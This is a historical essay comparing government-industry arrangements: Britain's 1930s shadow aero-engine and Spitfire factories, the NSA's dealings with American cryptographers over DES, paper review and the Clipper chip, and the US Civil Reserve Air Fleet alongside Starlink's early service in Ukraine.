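The engine factories made the Bristol Mercury, designed by the Bristol Aeroplane Company. The Air Ministry wanted each car maker to produce one of two large sections of the engine, so that the industry would learn enough to build complete engines in a war. The car makers preferred to divide the engine into smaller groups of parts. They argued that the ministry's plan would double the cost of specialised tools and might cause delay. Bristol agreed, because it would have fewer people to supervise under the car makers' plan. Disney, the ministry's director of production, thought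 their plan cumbersome and vulnerable to bombing, but Swinton accepted it because there was so little time. Wolseley and Singer, two of the original seven firms, dropped out, and the other five shared the work with Bristol, in a division that Ritchie gives in hours.

| Firm | Work on each engine | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Crankshaft, reduction gear, assembly and testing | 676 |
| Standard | Cylinders | 676 |
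| Rover | Connecting rods, pistons, valves, cam | 715 |
| Humber | Blower and rear cover, petrol pump | 700 |
| Daimler | Crankcase, oil sump, air intake, rocker gear | 729 |
| Bristol | Assembly and testing | 250 |

The hours are nearly equal among the car makers, so none of them could complain of a much heavier burden. But a delay at any one firm could hold up all the others. In February 1937 Humber needed 3,000 drawings for tools and had received only 210 from Bristol. It then had technical trouble with the blower, which forces air into the engine, and by December its delays threatened the whole group's output. The group was originally meant to deliver 4,000 engines by April 1939. By June it had delivered no more than about 3,150.

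The Air Ministry was not a reliable partner either. In October 1937 it authorised the firms to buy materials for another 450 engines, then withdrew permission a few days later because the Cabinet had not settled the next programme. Disney soon advised factory managers, unofficially, to slow to the pace of the slowest firm so that they would not run out of work. The ministry ordered 2,000 more engines only after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938.

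Ritchie finds no evidence that a shortage of engines delayed aircraft production in this period. By June 1940 the car makers' shadow factories were making 747 engines a month. Their first 500 engines cost an average of £1,915 each and their third 500 cost £1,197, while Bristol's own cost nearly £1,500. The shadow factories worked on a larger scale than Bristol, so their lower costs do not prove that the car makers were better managers, but the car makers had clearly mastered an unfamiliar product.

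The airframe factories were less useful at first. The terms covered cost and supervision, but the ministry had to give the factories designs that were already complete. By the time they began production in 1938, the Battle bomber was obsolete and newer types had overtaken the Blenheim.

### Who would share a design

The established engine makers worried that they would be training future competitors. Bristol insisted that the car makers should not use the scheme to enter the aero-engine business permanently. Some car makers would have liked to build complete engines, but the deadline and a firm commitment to only 1,500 engines put them off. With some protection for its peacetime market, Bristol was very cooperative. It set up an office to supply the other firms with drawings and manuals, trained their staff alongside its own, and let them copy its methods in almost every detail. Swinton noted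 that Bristol's managers had "not cavilled at financial provisions".

Rolls-Royce resisted for longer. In 1934 government planners had proposed that Humber learn to make Rolls-Royce's Kestrel engine. Rolls-Royce did not want to reveal trade secrets to a possible competitor, so it enlarged its own factory and gave more work to subcontractors instead. At the end of 1936 the Air Ministry calculated that it would need 10,000 Rolls-Royce engines a year in a war, but the company still did not want a shadow factory. Besides its commercial objection, it argued that it expected to keep changing its new Merlin engine, while long production runs suited a design that stayed the same.

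In September 1937 Ernest Hives, general works manager of Rolls-Royce, changed his mind about shadow production. He feared the ministry might ask the existing shadow group to build Rolls-Royce engines, and he told the board that without shadow production "our business will necessarily be restricted". He wanted Rolls-Royce to manage the new factory itself, and Swinton agreed. Work on a factory at Crewe began after the ministry approved a larger air programme in 1938. A year later the ministry also started a Merlin factory run by Ford, the kind of arrangement Rolls-Royce had been trying to avoid.

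The shadow group gave the ministry an alternative, so a company that stayed outside the group might miss the largest orders. Hives was no more willing than before to give secrets away, but refusing had become riskier. Rolls-Royce's cooperation therefore owed more to the threat of a second supplier than to three years of discussion.

### Nuffield and Castle Bromwich

Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, also controlled Wolseley, one of the firms that left the engine scheme. United Press Association's *Aero Engines* reported his side of the dispute in October 1936. He said he had built an aero-engine factory in 1929 because the country might need experienced firms in an emergency, and had spent £500,000 of his own money on it. By his account, he offered to build 2,000 Bristol engines there at the price the ministry was already paying, but the ministry refused and asked him to put up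 a new factory at public expense while his own stood idle. He thought making an engine in parts in seven factories was "not a workable scheme".

The ministry replied that his offer would add little to the extra capacity it needed for a war, and that he could expect no orders once the RAF's expansion was complete. Hansard's *Defence aero engines for the RAF* records Swinton telling the House of Lords that he had acted on the advice of the experienced firms in the scheme. These firms had an interest in the plan he chose. Lord Sempill complained in the same debate that the ministry had kept a list of approved manufacturers since 1920 and had never added an outsider to it. Lord Strabolgi, for the Labour opposition, saw a reason for such lists. The approved firms had kept expensive plant running through years when hardly anyone was buying, and would naturally object if a newcomer took the orders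 when demand returned.

Nuffield had weakened his bargaining position by building his factory before anyone had agreed to use it or pay for it. Personal friction made agreement harder. Swinton had declined to see him when he first asked, and The Spectator's *Lord Nuffield and Lord Swinton* (1936) blamed incompatible temperaments as well as incompatible methods. Nuffield closed the engine factory and said that its tools would be used for Army work, perhaps on tank engines. Humber's later troubles suggest that he was partly right about the risks of divided production, though his own factory would not have trained the rest of the car industry.

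Swinton resigned in May 1938 and Sir Kingsley Wood replaced him. Consultation then became more regular. The chairman of the aircraft makers' trade association sat on the ministry's new supply committee, alongside a Treasury official who could approve spending, and senior executives attended many of its meetings. Ritchie judges this arrangement far more effective than the occasional meetings of the previous three years, because it made both sides more realistic about how long a new aircraft would take to produce.

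The same year, Nuffield's organisation agreed to run a state-owned factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, with a planned capacity of 240 Spitfire fighters a month. Nuffield's business was mass production, but the Spitfire was hard to mass-produce. It had taken about 340,000 hours of design work, compared with 180,000 for a typical single-engined fighter, and its designers were still modifying it. No finished Spitfire had left the factory by early June 1940, according to WIAS's *Wartime Shadow Factory System*, a local industrial history.

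On 20 May 1940 Lord Beaverbrook, the new minister for aircraft production, told Vickers-Armstrong to take over the Castle Bromwich factory. Vickers owned Supermarine, which had designed the Spitfire. Vickers managers found that the tooling was incomplete and that the system for moving parts through the machine shop had broken down. They brought in experienced staff, ordered 24 more jigs for assembling wings, and asked another company, Joseph Lucas, to reorganise the machine shop. Castle Bromwich delivered an average of 39 Spitfires a month from July to September and 76 a month from October to December, still less than a third of the planned 240. By then it was making more than Supermarine's Southampton factories, where German bombing had cut output from 121 a month to 59.

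It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Vickers. Ritchie allows that the factory may already have overcome many of its early problems, and WIAS thinks the removal of Nuffield's managers was perhaps slightly unfair. Ritchie believes Beaverbrook was acting on the advice of Sir Charles Craven, who had been managing director of Vickers-Armstrong until that April. Craven knew the Spitfire business well, but he was recommending his old firm. The state could make the change quickly because it owned the factory, so it needed only a new manager and not Nuffield's agreement to sell.

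### No money, or better tests?

The lack of commercial interest made some things easier for the scientists. Tizard could report, without losing a contract, that interception would not work at night, and he had no reason to hide a good idea from the RAF. Bristol and Rolls-Royce had to think about what their rivals would learn. The committee dealt with radar at the stage when there was least to sell, but radar became a business once the RAF needed equipment for a whole chain of stations and companies such as Metropolitan-Vickers and Cossor were paid to build it.

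Lindemann's case shows that people with no commercial interest and the same aim can still fall out badly enough to break up a committee. The firms in the engine group were competitors working for money, yet they produced thousands of engines whose parts fitted together. Grace's Guide's *Shadow Factories* describes how government inspectors examined all the components and the first engine assembled from them went to Bristol for testing. Inspectors and testers could find out whether Humber's blower worked without having to trust the firm's intentions.

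The Daventry experiment tested Watson-Watt's idea within weeks, before officials released the £10,000, and the trials at Biggin Hill found problems while most of the radar chain was still unbuilt. Castle Bromwich had no comparable test early enough to help, and Nuffield's promise of 240 aircraft a month was much harder to check before the factory was finished. The ministry could have set intermediate targets for tools, parts and trained staff, but it could not have determined from a missed target whether the manager or the changing design was at fault.

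These cases support testing as the better explanation, although there are few of them and they differ in much besides money. An experiment with one bomber is far cheaper than a trial of a factory. Independence probably also helped the scientists test their ideas more honestly. A manufacturer had more reason to put off a test because it could lose the contract if its factory failed, whereas a scientist whose idea failed at Biggin Hill risked embarrassment.

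## The NSA and American cryptographers, 1975–1993

In the 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) feared the strong encryption that civilians were developing, whereas the British government of the 1930s had wanted more of what its scientists and car makers could produce. The NSA, which now also takes part in testing AI models, reads foreign governments' messages and protects those of its own government. Strong encryption could protect American banks, but foreign governments could use it too.

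### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called NIST, asked for an encryption method to protect unclassified government data. The bureau would publish the method in full, so security had to depend on a secret key alone. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, few people in business or universities knew much about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. After consulting the NSA, the bureau chose a design from IBM, which had begun working on encryption to protect cash machines. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, the head of the IBM team, a security clearance and worked with him on the details. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

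The length of the key was one of those details. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on declassified documents and interviews with participants, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, and so halves the work of an attacker who tries them all. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million machine that would try every 56-bit key within a day. The same machine would try every 48-bit key within six minutes, but would take up to 256 days to try every 64-bit key.

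| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 280 trillion | under 6 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 1 day |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 256 days |

Most participants expected a cheaper and much slower machine, which would cost $10–12 million and take between six months and ten years to try every key. These estimates come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a staff report on complaints about the NSA. By 1998 a $220,000 machine could find a key in a few days, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told Stanford Magazine decades later that the agency had wanted encryption strong enough to keep out business competitors but not a determined foreign state.

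Critics also worried about eight tables inside DES, called S-boxes. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, and in every round each table replaces six bits with four. The rest of the method is so regular that DES would be easy to break if it had no tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a pattern in the tables, a "trap door" that would let it read messages without the key. At the NSA's request, IBM withheld some of its reasons for choosing the tables, so outsiders could not check whether the suspicion was right.

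Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, finally gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known since 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then compares the results. In each round, DES combines message bits with key bits using "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose two messages have a 1 and a 0 in the same position. A key bit of 0 leaves both unchanged, and a key bit of 1 flips both. They differ either way, so the attacker can follow the difference into the tables without knowing the key.

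If a table usually turned a given input difference into the same output difference, an attacker could predict the path of the difference through all 16 rounds and use pairs of messages that followed it to help find the key. IBM therefore required that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference. A prediction about one table is then right at most a quarter of the time, and a prediction about ten tables at most about one time in a million. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. They estimated that breaking DES this way would require about 160 trillion chosen blocks of text, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

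The tables therefore made DES stronger, but who deserves the credit is less clear. Coppersmith describes them as IBM's work, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had assisted only indirectly and had not tampered with the design. But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, who had served on one of the agency's evaluation teams, as saying "We had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough. Coppersmith and George may each have favoured their own organisation, but they agree that the aim was to strengthen the tables, and the difficulty of Biham and Shamir's attack supports that account.

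George also said that the NSA wanted to be sure that no attack on DES was better than trying every key. With the shorter key, a rich government would be able to afford that, but few other attackers would. This was a reasonable compromise for an agency with two missions, but the NSA did not admit to it. In 1979 Inman said that the allegation that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it was "totally false", which was fair about the tables but misleading about the key.

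The consultation worked well for IBM, which got its design adopted and kept the NSA's secret until after other researchers published the attack. But the secrecy also prevented the NSA from clearing its name. By the time Coppersmith explained the tables, outside cryptographers had distrusted the agency for nearly twenty years.

### Letters and secrecy orders

University researchers had no similar arrangement with the NSA. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced a related system, RSA, and received 7,000 requests for their technical report. The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even though the two men had discovered it without access to any secrets. Hellman had tried to avoid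 a conflict by asking the agency's staff which subjects to stay away from, but they would not tell him. An answer might have hinted at which codes the NSA could break.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing papers on cryptography could violate arms export regulations, which covered encryption devices and technical data about them. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at the institute's upcoming symposium. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he advised against letting the students present, because the university might find it harder to justify paying for a student's defence. In October Hellman gave their papers while they stood on stage, and the government took no action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had acted on his own,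 although NSA officials had been considering the same use of the law.

The government had firmer power over inventors. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that in October 1977 George Davida's university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. About six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA told the engineers that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

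In May 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional if used to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this opinion was not binding, but it made any prosecution look risky. The US government had much weaker powers to compel cryptographers than Britain had held over its railways, so the NSA had more reason to bargain.

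### Inman's call for a dialogue

Meyer wrote his letter on Inman's first day as director. Inman first tried legislation, and his lawyers drafted a bill to let a new board restrict publications on cryptography for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The bill made no progress because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.

Inman also went to California to find out why researchers cared about encryption, since the only early private buyers he knew of were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. At Berkeley he argued fruitlessly with a hostile faculty for an hour. Then Michael Heyman, the vice-chancellor, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if Inman were telling the truth, and they began to discuss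 compromises.

In early 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and called for a dialogue with researchers. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, quotes him as saying that others feared the government had too much power over private cryptography, while he worried it had "too little". He needed the researchers' consent because he had failed to get more control from Congress.

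Disputes over research money continued in the meantime. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the research that Adleman and Rivest had proposed could harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for funding instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF funded him, but under the terms of his grant, if any results might need classification, he had to withhold them for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

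### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Hellman and Davida took part. The group neither sought nor received security clearances, so members could not see the secret evidence behind the NSA's fears. They accepted the need for some restraint only as a working hypothesis.

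The group rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, and they recommended one with five steps.

1. After consulting the professional societies, the NSA decides which research areas to cover.
2. It invites authors to send it their papers when they submit them to a journal.
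3. The NSA promptly returns each paper with any changes, deletions or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees may appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of them and the president's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to publish, whatever the NSA or the committee recommends.

Davida dissented because he opposed any restraint. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the report as support for controls. Hellman voted for the scheme. He had come to accept that the government had a legitimate security interest in his field.

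By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It judged that two had implications for national security, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. The reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. In return, the NSA started funding unclassified research and helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

Pierce nevertheless judged the scheme a failure in 1984, citing a book on the NSA that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That description is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers sent to the agency, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. Pierce was arguing for legislation, so he had a reason to stress the scheme's weaknesses. But MIT already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, so some of the 46 might have reached the agency without the scheme.

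The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through, and that it was dangerous to review papers at the same time as the journals did. The review continued for about a decade. Inman recalled that it eventually "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography.

### The Clipper chip

The study group's scheme covered research papers, but by the early 1990s companies were also selling encryption. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more secure while meeting the needs of law enforcement, according to a report by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994).

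The programme relied on a chip called Clipper, which used an encryption method designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy. At the start of a call, the two telephones would agree on a temporary key, and the chip would transmit a copy of that key encrypted under the permanent one. Police with legal authority to tap the call could obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen, while any other eavesdropper would hear only noise.

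The government did not ban other encryption, so it needed companies to choose Clipper, and most refused. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held. The encryption method was secret, so independent cryptographers could not examine it freely, and after DES many were unwilling to trust the NSA's assurance that it was secure. Software companies also did not want to depend on a special chip. AT&T agreed to use Clipper in a telephone security device, but few private customers bought it.

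In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the police access. The receiving chip tested the transmitted copy of the key with a check only 16 bits long, so about one in 65,536 random fakes would pass, and a computer could keep trying fakes until one did. The government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

Export controls still gave the government some leverage, since a company could sell strong encryption at home but often not abroad. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested, called for looser controls. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that the study found arms export law inadequate for regulating encryption. The government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. In 1997 NIST sought a replacement for DES through an open competition,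 and it adopted one in 2001.

### What voluntary review left unsettled

The review scheme can look like a success because it required little of researchers. It ran alongside the journals' own review, so it took authors hardly any extra time, and they could ignore the NSA's advice. The NSA saw new work early and could argue for changes. Both sides used the arrangement for about ten years, and there is no sign that either broke its terms.

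But the scheme was never tested on a hard case. The papers that had alarmed the NSA most, by Diffie and Hellman and by the RSA inventors, came out before it existed. Two disagreements that ended amicably can't show what authors would have done if the agency had asked them not to publish the most important paper of their careers. The NSA's fear of a breakthrough paper was reasonable in this respect, because the scheme gave it no way to stop one.

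Alternatively, the scheme may have failed because it never settled who would decide when customers wanted encryption that the NSA wanted to break. Stanford Magazine argues that once the agency saw it could not win the argument over publication, it turned to research funding and technical standards, where it had more control. The shift was less clear-cut than that, because the NSA had already influenced DES and reviewed grant proposals before the study group met. But it kept those powers afterwards, and the group's procedure did not apply to them. When Clipper arrived, government and industry still had not agreed how to weigh lost exports against lost wiretaps.

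The study group can't fairly be blamed for leaving open a question about products, because its task was to deal with papers. Giving the NSA the final say might also have been a mistake. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the new encryption had spread abroad much more slowly than he expected, so it did less damage to intelligence than he had feared. He said that in hindsight he would have been more interested in getting strong encryption to American companies quickly, and he cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's designs as an example of the harm weak commercial security could do. Hellman also had regrets, saying he had listened to his ego during the dispute, though he would still have done most of the same things. Both men were speaking more than thirty years later, and Inman, as a former NSA director, may not be free to describe everything the agency lost.

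The first reading fairly describes what happened with papers, but the second explains more about Clipper. Hardly anyone's income depended on whether an author changed a paragraph for the NSA. A telephone maker that installed Clipper risked losing foreign customers, and the easier export licences the government offered in return were worth little if those customers did not want the product.

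## Airlines with agreed wartime terms, and Starlink without them

The NSA's review of research papers was never tested by a hard case, but the US military's agreement with the airlines has been used in three emergencies. The Pentagon called up airliners for both wars against Iraq and for the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. Each time, existing contracts set out what the airlines would supply and how the government would pay. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had no comparable agreement when it switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine in February 2022. Starlink was very useful to Ukraine, but the company and the governments involved had to work out payment, coverage and military use during the war, and people still disagree about some of what happened.

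### What an airline pledges

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a pool of airliners that US airlines have promised to the military for emergencies. Chenoweth's *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (1993), a RAND study that the Air Force sponsored, traces it to the start of the Korean War in 1950. The military air transport service could spare only 100 of its 295 aircraft for the Pacific, and it lost time contracting with airlines for more. In February 1951, President Truman ordered officials to draw up a permanent plan, which the Air Force presented to airline executives in March 1952.

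An airline that joins signs a contract for a certain number and type of aircraft. It must also have four crews for each aircraft, not counting military reservists, who might have to join their own units in a war. Under the contract in force in 1990, the military could use the aircraft for an average of up to ten hours a day. The airline keeps its planes and operates them with its own pilots, while the Air Force decides what they carry, where and when. The Air Force does not let an airline pledge its whole fleet, because it does not want any airline to depend too much on government business.

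The military can call up the aircraft in three stages, each of which includes the aircraft in the stages before it. The 1990 figures here are Chenoweth's, and the later ones come from *Military Readiness* (2002), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Stage | Purpose | Aircraft, July 1990 | Aircraft, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional crisis | 38 | 78 |
| II | Major war | 187 | 291 |
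| III | National mobilisation | 506 | 927 |

The small first stage suits the airlines because they compete with one another. It takes only a few aircraft from each, so no airline loses many customers to a rival that kept its planes.

In 1990 the head of the Air Force's airlift command could activate Stage I on his own authority. Stages II and III needed the defense secretary's authority, and Stage III also needed the president or Congress to declare an emergency. Today the commander of US Transportation Command can activate any stage with the defense secretary's approval, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Airlines then have 24 to 72 hours to get aircraft and crews ready, though they may refuse missions because of operational risk. The scheme has its legal roots in the Defense Production Act, so the government has compulsory powers in reserve, but in practice the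 government relies on the contracts.

### How a pledge earns business

In return for its pledge, an airline can bid for the military's peacetime flights, which the Pentagon reserves for airlines in the scheme. It gets no fee for the pledge itself. The Pentagon gives each pledged aircraft points by comparing its capacity and speed with those of a Boeing 747-100. An airline's share of the points determines how much of the peacetime business it can bid for.

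In the 2002 fiscal year, the Pentagon's contracts for commercial cargo flights totaled about $753 million, so an airline with 7 per cent of the cargo points could bid for about $53 million of this business. But GAO found two airlines whose actual share of the business was very different from their share of the points. The dollar amounts below assume that GAO's percentages refer to money rather than flights.

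| Aircraft pledged | Share of cargo points | Business in proportion to points | Share of business received | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 wide-bodies smaller than a 747 | 41% | $309 million | about 4% | $30 million |
| Ten 747s | 7% | $53 million | 37% | $279 million |

GAO does not name the first airline, but only FedEx had pledged more than 100 cargo aircraft. The airline got so little business because the Air Force usually asked for planes that could carry 90 tons, which in practice meant 747s. Officials said standard military pallets fitted into a 747, but handlers had to take them apart and rebuild them for smaller planes. Yet more than 40 per cent of the 747 flights had empty pallet positions and carried less than 55.7 tons, the load at which the Air Force covered its costs. Some cargo airlines told GAO they might reduce their pledges or leave.

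The Pentagon sets the airlines' pay in advance, at a fixed rate per mile for each type of aircraft. The rate covers the airlines' average costs plus a return on investment and does not depend on the load. In 2002 a round trip from Dover, Delaware, to Ramstein in Germany cost the Pentagon $200,356 by 747 and $166,963 by DC-10. Because the rate reflects an average, an airline that spends more than its competitors bears most of the extra cost itself, unlike the British railways of 1914.

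The government also has to provide insurance, because private insurers may cancel their cover or raise their prices when a war begins. In 1990, the Transportation Department insured airlines against acts of war, such as a missile strike, if they had paid a $200 fee for each pledged aircraft. The Pentagon covered other losses on military missions, such as damage from a fuel truck accident.

### The first activation, 1990–91

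After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, airlines volunteered some aircraft, but rising insurance costs discouraged others, and the military soon had more soldiers to move than the volunteers could carry. On 17 August the head of the airlift command activated Stage I, which gave him 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. The defense secretary activated Stage II in January 1991, minutes after the air war began and without warning the airlines. This raised the total to 77 passenger and 39 cargo aircraft, though the additional passenger aircraft did not have to enter service until the troops started coming home.

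Airlines carried more than 60 per cent of the troops who travelled by air and about a quarter of the air cargo. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990* counts 5,460 missions and 726,000 passengers, at a cost of $1.4 billion. The officers and airline representatives Chenoweth interviewed agreed that the operation had succeeded, but they had many complaints.

Insurance caused some of the worst trouble. The two programmes started a week apart, and neither began automatically when the military activated the fleet. The war-risk insurance did not cover flights between two American airports, even when the aircraft was only stopping for fuel on its way to Saudi Arabia. At first, officials reportedly asked for up to three quotes from private insurers for each mission and each aircraft, so an airline that swapped planes had to start again. Within weeks they began approving whole types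 of aircraft for longer periods. Several airlines said they would have volunteered more planes before the activation if the insurance had been in place.

The airlines also complained that the military used their aircraft inefficiently. They often had only three to five days' notice of a mission, and their planes then waited at crowded airfields for cargo. The military paid only for completed missions, so the airlines bore the cost of these delays, even when the military had caused them. The airlines wanted a higher rate for wartime flying. Some people thought they had already made excessive profits, which the airlines denied, and Chenoweth had no data to settle the matter.

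Some troops boarded with loaded weapons and put hand grenades in the seat pockets. Several civilian crews reportedly refused to fly with them, and the airline sometimes had to send a replacement crew.

In late 1990 the airlift command asked the airlines how they would react if it activated Stage II. The airlines wanted the command to wait, because cargo airlines expected to make much of their money before Christmas. Some officials Chenoweth interviewed thought airline lobbying may have prevented a December activation, but the command said it had not needed the extra cargo planes until January. If the lobbying did work, the airlines influenced the timing of an activation that the military was supposed to decide.

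The military also lacked terms for carrying the wounded. The Air Force planned to turn Boeing 767s into flying hospital wards, but it had introduced the idea only in 1990 and assigned the aircraft to Stage III, which officials thought they were unlikely to activate. When war approached, they asked Delta, TWA and American to volunteer the planes. The contract had rates for seats and cargo but not for stretchers, so the two sides had to negotiate a price. They also had to decide who would be liable for the patients. An international treaty limited an airline's liability only if it offered passengers the chance to buy more insurance, and some of the wounded might be unconscious. The war ended before the airlines signed anything, but fortunately US casualties were low.

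Both sides used these experiences to improve the terms. A new contract guaranteed eight hours' pay a day for each activated aircraft, for up to 30 days, whether or not it flew. The government extended its war-risk insurance to domestic legs of military missions, and the Air Force moved the hospital aircraft to Stage II.

The airlines stayed in the program, although for a while some seemed likely to leave. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992) reported that some airlines had suggested they might reduce their participation, partly because they now thought another activation was more likely. The number of pledged aircraft fell from 506 to 476 by July 1993. GAO's 1996 review, also called *Military Airlift*, found that airlines had pledged slightly less cargo capacity than the Pentagon required but more than enough passenger capacity. By 2002 they had pledged nearly twice the requirement for both.

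### The activations of 2003 and 2021

The second activation came in February 2003, before the US invasion of Iraq. Gilmore (2003) reported that the Pentagon could have called on 47 passenger and 31 cargo aircraft from 22 airlines but used only the passenger aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, military transports and volunteers from the airlines were already carrying enough cargo. The call-up started on 8 February and was due to end on 18 June, when volunteers could meet the need for passenger flights too, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reserve air fleet call-up ending* (2003). The airlines moved nearly 100,000 troops, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *2003*.

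On 22 August 2021, the Pentagon activated 18 aircraft from six airlines to help evacuate people from Afghanistan after the Taliban took Kabul. WHYY's *The Pentagon is calling on 6 U.S. airlines to help* (2021) lists four from United, two from Hawaiian and three each from American, Atlas, Delta and Omni. They began flying the next day, according to Janes. The aircraft carried evacuees onwards from bases and temporary havens elsewhere, and did not fly to Kabul.

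The DoD Inspector General's *The DoD's Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2022) found that officials had looked for volunteers first, kept the airlines informed and activated the aircraft on time. It recommended no changes. But this activation, which involved 18 aircraft flying between safe airports, was a much easier test than the Gulf War.

### Do airlines join for the peacetime business?

Peacetime business seems to matter more to the airlines than being ready for a war. GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) describes airlines as pledging aircraft in exchange for that business, and the complaints of 2002 were about who got it. A Congressional Research Service report, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008), called the relationship symbiotic but warned that the two sides' interests could diverge. If the military stopped using the airlines in peacetime, they might leave, and it would lose its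 reserve.

The scheme's defenders can reply that peacetime business is how the government pays for readiness. The government does get readiness in return. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found during the Iraq war that airlines were committing nearly double the aircraft needed for the most demanding war plans. The Pentagon inspects the airlines every year, and one that GAO visited had ten crews for each aircraft instead of the required four. In the 2002 fiscal year, the war in Afghanistan created as much demand as a Stage I activation, and the airlines met it voluntarily.

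In 2002 FedEx apparently received about a tenth of the business that its points would have suggested, but it was still in the scheme in March 2025, according to Air Mobility Command's list of members. It may have stayed because the military has let airlines pool their pledges and divide the resulting business among themselves, so an airline with many points may profit from them without flying much of the cargo. FedEx may also have valued the relationship for other reasons.

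The reply is persuasive that airlines will deliver, whatever their motives, since they have done so three times. It is less persuasive that they will still be in the scheme when the next war starts. Military traffic is heaviest during wars, so the reward for pledging aircraft shrinks in a long peace. In 2013, as the war in Afghanistan wound down, the Pentagon's demand for airlift looked likely to fall by at least 66 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same article reported that between 2002 and 2010 military crews had flown more hours than their training required, and the Pentagon could have given some of that work to the airlines. A more recent article in the magazine says that membership had stayed above 25 airlines for three years, so the drop in business did not destroy the scheme.

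### Starlink's first months in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Musk in a tweet for Starlink service. By 27 February Musk had announced that it was available, though Barrett reported in *Elon Musk says Starlink has expanded its internet service to Ukraine* (2022) that it was unclear whether anyone could use it yet. Users needed a terminal, a small dish that connects to the satellites. SpaceX and several governments soon began supplying thousands of terminals.

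Starlink arrived in Ukraine about as fast as an airline has to respond to an activation, without a standing channel. But nobody had agreed who would pay for the service in a long war, where it would work, or what the army could do with it. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it for surveillance drones and aiming artillery, uses well beyond ordinary internet access.

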